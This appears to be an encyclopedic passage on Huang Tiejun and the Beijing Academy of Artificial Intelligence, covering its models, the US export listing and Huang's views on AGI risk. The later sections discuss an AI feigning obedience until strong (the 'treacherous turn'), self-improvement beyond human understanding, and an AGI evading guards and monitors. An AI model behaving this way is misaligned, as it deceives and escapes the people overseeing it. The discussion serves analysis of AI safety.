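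### Emu and the biological models

Emu, BAAI's best-known model since WuDao, was developed mainly during Wang's tenure. It extends the next-token prediction of language models to images, video and actions. One network converts each small area of an image into a code from a fixed list, so the image becomes a sequence, like a sentence. The main model learns to predict the next code, and a decoder turns the predicted codes back into an image. According to a *Nature* paper on the third version, Emu3, this single method could both interpret and generate images about as well as established specialist systems. Huang often presents Emu in his talks, but this does not show that he designed it.

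His influence is easier to see in BAAI's biological work. In his June 2026 speech, reported by 环球网, he grouped the digital worm with BAAI Heart (a simulated human heart trained on electrical recordings, scans and diagnoses) and OpenComplex (a model of biological molecules). He also described Brainμ 1.0, which converts brain recordings from humans, macaques and mice into tokens so that one model can analyse them all. These projects follow his principle of copying a biological structure and then training it. A university could have run any one of them, but an institute led by someone else would probably not have chosen all four.

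BAAI has also moved closer to finished products. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* that it released four AI agents at the 2026 conference. One helps doctors read heart MRI scans, and Wang said it diagnosed heart disease as accurately as the best specialists at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital. Anzhen helped develop the agent, so a trial at other hospitals would be more convincing, especially as Wang hopes smaller hospitals will use it. Another agent, AREX, helps with research, from searching the literature to writing the paper.

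BAAI gives away much of its software. FastMoE, which the WuDao team wrote to train mixture-of-experts models, was an early example. Later ones include BGE, a set of models for searching text by meaning, and FlagOS, which helps the same AI program run on chips from different makers. FlagOS became more important to BAAI in 2025, when the United States restricted what the academy could buy.

### The US trade restriction

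On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring American products to support China's military modernisation. It said the two had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The bureau named no model, chip or purchase, and did not say which of the two had done what. Their listed addresses include neighbouring units on the same floor of a Beijing office building.

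Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything that US export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default. The rule also covers some products made abroad with American technology. China already had trouble buying the most advanced AI chips, so the listing probably matters most for less advanced chips, software and equipment. BAAI will find it hard to get off the list, because the committee in charge can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had listed Zhipu two months earlier.

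BAAI called the decision a mistake and demanded its reversal, Chen reported in *Research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. In the statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI described itself as "a private non-profit scientific research institution". That may be legally accurate, but it omits that the city government founded and paid for it. BAAI also pointed out that its research was publicly accessible, according to Cheng (2025) in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. This is a fair point about secrecy but doesn't answer the accusation, since armed forces can use public models too. The bureau published no evidence that outsiders could check.

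### The conference

The Wire China expected the listing to make international work on AI risks harder. BAAI's annual conference offers some evidence on whether foreigners have stayed away. It began in October 2019 as a meeting for specialists, with about 1,500 researchers in the audience and more than 100 invited experts. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told them that human-level AI was still far off and warned against treating it as imminent.

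The eighth conference, in June 2026, drew more than 10,000 people in person. It focused on AI agents and world models, and attendees could send an agent to listen to sessions they couldn't attend. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, reported 25 seminars and more than 600,000 registrations since 2019. The American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie spoke in Beijing, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), spoke by video. 环球网 also listed Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT among the participating organisations. The US had restricted sales to the academy, which hosted the conference, more than a year earlier.

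## What he has written and said about AGI and its risks

Huang had been writing about machines more intelligent than people for almost five years when a vice-minister told BAAI's first conference in 2019 that human-level AI was still far off. Since 2015, Huang has expected AGI to arrive in about 2045. He thinks people should build it, though he doubts they could control it.

### The "super brain" and the exchange with Zhou Zhihua

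On 7 January 2015 the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* published an essay by Huang whose title asked whether humans could build a "super brain". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter article about Huang and two other researchers, he saw no fundamental barrier and thought engineers could copy the brain in hardware or simulate it. He expected the machine to then surpass the human brain, because electronic parts outperform nerve cells and a machine could work without rest, cooperate with any number of others and keep improving its own design. He thought the world would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people.

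Huang hoped a super brain would be less narrow-minded than its makers, and that humanity would eventually merge into its evolution. But he conceded that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether to expect angels or devils.

Some Chinese computer scientists were impatient with this kind of talk. That June, in a column for the China Computer Federation's magazine, Wang (2015) asked whether the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was a scientific theory or junk science. Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to correct an American blog post about superintelligence that had spread widely on WeChat in translation.

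The same magazine carried a more direct disagreement in early 2018, when Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote a two-page article on AGI and Huang answered it in the next issue. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which Huang co-wrote, summarises both sides. Zhou said that recent progress had come from narrow AI, which needs a separate system for each kind of task. He said that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI, and he thought its dangers were a reason not to start. Huang replied that people shouldn't confine themselves to narrow AI, that nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence, and that great scientific questions such as consciousness still needed answers.

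Huang was the better forecaster, since leading laboratories were openly pursuing AGI within a few years. But Zhou was giving advice, and Huang's prediction that others would ignore it doesn't show that the advice was bad. Huang's side does seem to be the popular one in China. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) found that most of their Chinese respondents thought people could and should build strong AI, though more of them expected it after 2050 than before.

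### Seven authors on the dangers of AGI

The paper by Liu and colleagues is the most detailed work on AGI risk that lists Huang as an author. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it and published it in one of its journals on 1 June 2021, the day BAAI launched WuDao 2.0. Liu Yuqing is the first of the seven authors, Huang the sixth and Gao Wen the last, so not every sentence is necessarily Huang's. His influence is still clear, because four of the 23 references are to his own writing.

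The paper identified three sources of risk. The first is that nobody can explain how the models work. If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate from statistics how often it is right, but they can't tell which facts about this patient it relied on. They also can't rule out that some pattern of noise in its spikes would change the diagnosis.

The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The examples are ordinary engineering failures, including a European rocket lost because a number was too large for the computer to store, and a stock market crash that began with a false assumption in trading software. The third, "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness", is specific to AGI. People can control the first version of a system, but one that rewrites the rules of its own development could improve itself far beyond their understanding.

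Liu and colleagues then proposed assessing the risk by ability, motivation and behaviour. The critical point for ability comes when computers can design AI without people. Motivation matters because an AI may obey while it is weak and stop once it is strong, a change that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". For the same reason, good behaviour in early tests is a poor guide to what a more capable system will do later. These warnings are sound and explain why assessment is hard, but the paper has no scale, test or threshold that a laboratory could apply.

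Much of this comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the authors cite five times. They take from it four ways of giving an AI safe motives:

- **Direct specification:** People write down rules or goals. An AI told to keep people smiling might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.
- **Domesticity:** People train the AI to have limited ambitions.
- **Augmentation:** People start with a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, though its motives may not survive the change.
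- **Indirect specification:** People give the AI a procedure for working out the right rules and let it do the reasoning.

The paper's best-known sentence also seems to come from Bostrom. It warns that if AI reaches an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote it in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* as evidence of concern among Chinese scientists. The passage closely follows the opening of Bostrom's chapter on the control problem, including the hope of setting the initial conditions so that the outcome is at least acceptable. Bostrom put the point as a conditional, whereas Liu and colleagues described catastrophe as inevitable unless people prevent it. The sentence is good evidence that Huang and his co-authors took Bostrom seriously, but not that they reached the conclusion independently.

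Their own proposals are more practical. They wanted explicit rules to block forbidden actions one at a time, and a separate monitor to follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the system if it went wrong. The monitor is essential because steps that may each be allowed, such as reading a file, opening a connection and sending data, can add up to a theft. Logogram compares these ideas with later Western work on AI control, which looks for safe ways to use AI systems that people don't trust. The authors also called for common technical standards, international cooperation and more trained specialists.

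Other parts of the paper are confused. As Logogram points out, it treats consciousness as a danger in one place but elsewhere recommends research that would help AGI develop it. The paper also suggests instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best. In the next paragraph, it says that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and could work only in a whole-brain simulation.

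The paper conflicts more deeply with Huang's own programme. Its first defence is to establish the theory behind AGI and make its models explainable, but elsewhere he defends building first and explaining later. In his 2026 essay for 北大国发院, he says a core risk is that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge in a large model or whether they will be good or bad. He also says progress will continue whether or not anyone ever explains them.

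### The pause letter and the stronger shield

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Logogram lists Huang among the signatories. The pause would have had little effect on BAAI, which had released nothing comparable to GPT-4 and could have kept working.

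Huang still defended the letter in a mid-2025 interview and said it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. This is implausible, as Logogram notes, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

In the same interview, Huang said people should respond to risk by speeding up defences rather than slowing AI down. He compared this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen.

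The two positions can be reconciled, since safeguards take time to build and a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI would give the people building them a head start. But Huang doesn't seem to have made this argument, and his later remark sounds more like a shift in emphasis away from pauses.

The metaphor works best for misuse. If criminals use AI to find holes in software, defenders can use AI to find and repair them first. It works less well for an AGI that acts on its own, because the danger then comes from the AI itself rather than from the people using it. If Huang's view of control is right, a shield made by people would fail because they would be less intelligent than the AGI. They would need help from another very capable AI, and would have to know that they could trust it.

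### Six levels and the year 2045

Huang presented a scale of AGI development at BAAI's 2024 conference and returned to it in June 2026. 环球网 reported the later version.

| Level | State of AI | Date | Risk or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below humans in cognition | Past | People misuse it |
| 1 | Above humans in cognition | Now | People must choose between giving up effort and "rational trust" |
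| 2 | Above humans in physical ability | About 2035 | People can no longer physically control it |
| 3 | Conscious, as perception and cognition combine | Not given | "Rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Self-aware | Not given | Humans may become a lesser species |
| 5 | Free of human knowledge and the design of the brain | Not given | AGI may explore the universe alone |

Huang writes in the July essay that he expects machines to overtake people physically within five to ten years and to become self-aware about a decade after that, which puts Level 4 at about 2045. Since his definition of AGI requires self-awareness, this is also his date for AGI.

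The 2021 paper tied loss of control to consciousness, but on his later scale people lose physical control at Level 2, before the machine is conscious. This is more sensible, because a system can resist its operators without being conscious if it has goals and the means to pursue them.

The forecast looks late compared with recent ones, such as that of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group that expects AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks much earlier than 2045. Most of the difference comes from how the two define the milestone. The group's definition doesn't require self-awareness and is closest to Level 1, which Huang thinks is already under way. By the usual definition of AGI, he may therefore expect it as early as the group does, or earlier.

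They probably do disagree about what happens next. Huang allows roughly a decade for robots to catch up and another for self-awareness. If AI overtakes the best human researchers, it should also speed up research on robots, so Huang needs to explain why the later steps would still take so long.

The 2045 date deserves little weight for two other reasons. Huang has kept it while his reasons for it have changed. In 2015 he expected AGI to run on hardware modelled on the brain, and the 2021 paper still relied on detailed studies of brains over the next 20 years. Large models on conventional chips have since become the leading route. The year was also a common guess from the start. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had named it in 2005, and Huang says that experts at a 2015 meeting, most likely the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, split evenly over whether AGI would come before or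 after it.

The last step of Huang's forecast may also be impossible to verify. He expects that people still won't understand consciousness in 2045. If so, they may be unable to tell a self-aware machine from one that has only learned to talk as if it were.

### Whether the more intelligent party must be in control

In the July essay, Huang bases his view of control on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves and each other. He says that an effective controller must be as complex as the system it controls, so the more intelligent party can control the less intelligent one. For example, humans can control monkeys, but not the other way around. He calls this principle an objective law that nobody can change.

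He doesn't name the principle, but it is most likely the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Suppose that a controller wants to keep something constant, that D different disturbances can affect it, and that the controller has R different responses. If each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, then the number of outcomes O has a lower limit:

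O ≥ D / R

With 12 disturbances and four responses, the controller can reduce the outcomes to three at best. It needs at least 12 responses to reduce them to one.

Huang's conclusion goes further than this. The law concerns only the number of disturbances that affect the thing being controlled, not the complexity of the whole system. A thermostat can keep a room warm by switching a heater on and off, though the air in the room is far more complex than the thermostat. Similarly, people wouldn't have to match an AGI's intelligence to control one fact about it, such as whether it can reach the internet. They could also reduce D. If withholding passwords and network access removed eight of the 12 disturbances, four responses might be enough.

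His argument is stronger if the AGI is trying to escape. An intelligent opponent looks for disturbances that its guards haven't thought of, so D is likely to grow with the AGI's intelligence, and the guards may not know how large D is. An AGI cut off from everything would also be of little use to people.

The second half of his claim, that the more intelligent party controls the other, doesn't follow from Ashby's law. The law gives a necessary condition for control, but meeting it doesn't guarantee control, and the law doesn't imply that the party with more responses would want to control anyone. The comparison with monkeys is also weak, because monkeys didn't design humans or choose what humans would want. People will have at least some influence over what an AGI wants, which is why the 2021 paper discusses motives at length. An AGI's intelligence makes it harder to control, perhaps much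 harder, but cybernetics doesn't prove that control is impossible.

Huang thinks AGI is worth building despite its risks. He argues that human intelligence is limited and that, without something more capable, some major problems may go unsolved for decades or forever. He says he took this side in 2019 at a follow-up to the 2015 meeting, while others there firmly opposed building AGI. Logogram reports that he has described AGI as a guardian of human civilisation that could help with climate change and expand into space while people look after the Earth.

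He also still says that nobody can stop AGI. This is the weakest part of his case, because AGI will arrive only if people keep funding it and working on it, and he chairs an institute that does both. Signing the 2023 letter made sense only if laboratories could stop for at least six months. Other Chinese researchers argue for restraint. Zeng Yi, the co-author of the 2023 survey, put safety ahead of speed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry".

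Huang is confident that people will find a way to live in harmony with a more intelligent machine and divide the work with it, but he doesn't say how. If he is right about control, the machine will set the terms. The outcome would then depend on its motives, yet he doesn't return in the essay to the 2021 paper's proposals for shaping them. Instead, he discusses how people will earn a living without traditional work and asks scholars in the humanities and social sciences to help them find a new purpose.

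### BAAI's own work on safety

In May 2019, while Huang was dean of BAAI, the academy published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua and other organisations. The 15 voluntary principles asked developers to make AI more reliable and controllable, and encouraged research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

In March 2024 BAAI initiated a two-day closed meeting in Beijing for more than 30 experts, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), Zhang Hongjiang and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, chaired it. The meeting's statement proposed red lines for AI: no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its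 own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things.

It is unclear whether Huang signed. Wasil and Durgin list Zhang but not Huang among the major signatories, and Tsinghua AIR doesn't name Huang among the participants, but both lists are partial. The first red line would rule out the self-improving super brain he described in his 2015 essay unless people approved each step.

Safety researchers also spoke at BAAI's annual conference. At a panel there in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Eight months later, China launched its counterpart to the British and American institutes as a network of existing organisations, including BAAI. The network mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself.

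Logogram says that BAAI has not been a major producer of work on AI safety and security, and contrasts it with Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active safety groups in China. But Singer and colleagues name BAAI among three members of the network that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. The three members' evaluations range from checks for content that the Chinese government considers harmful to tests of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of such evaluations is sometimes unclear.

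Both judgements can be right, because testing finished models is different from inventing ways to make them safe. In 2023, an earlier meeting in the same series as the Beijing dialogue asked leading developers to spend one-third of their research budgets on safety. Huang's own standard, equal spending on risk and development, is stricter. BAAI's known safety work gives little sign that it meets either standard, though only a breakdown of its budget could show whether it does.
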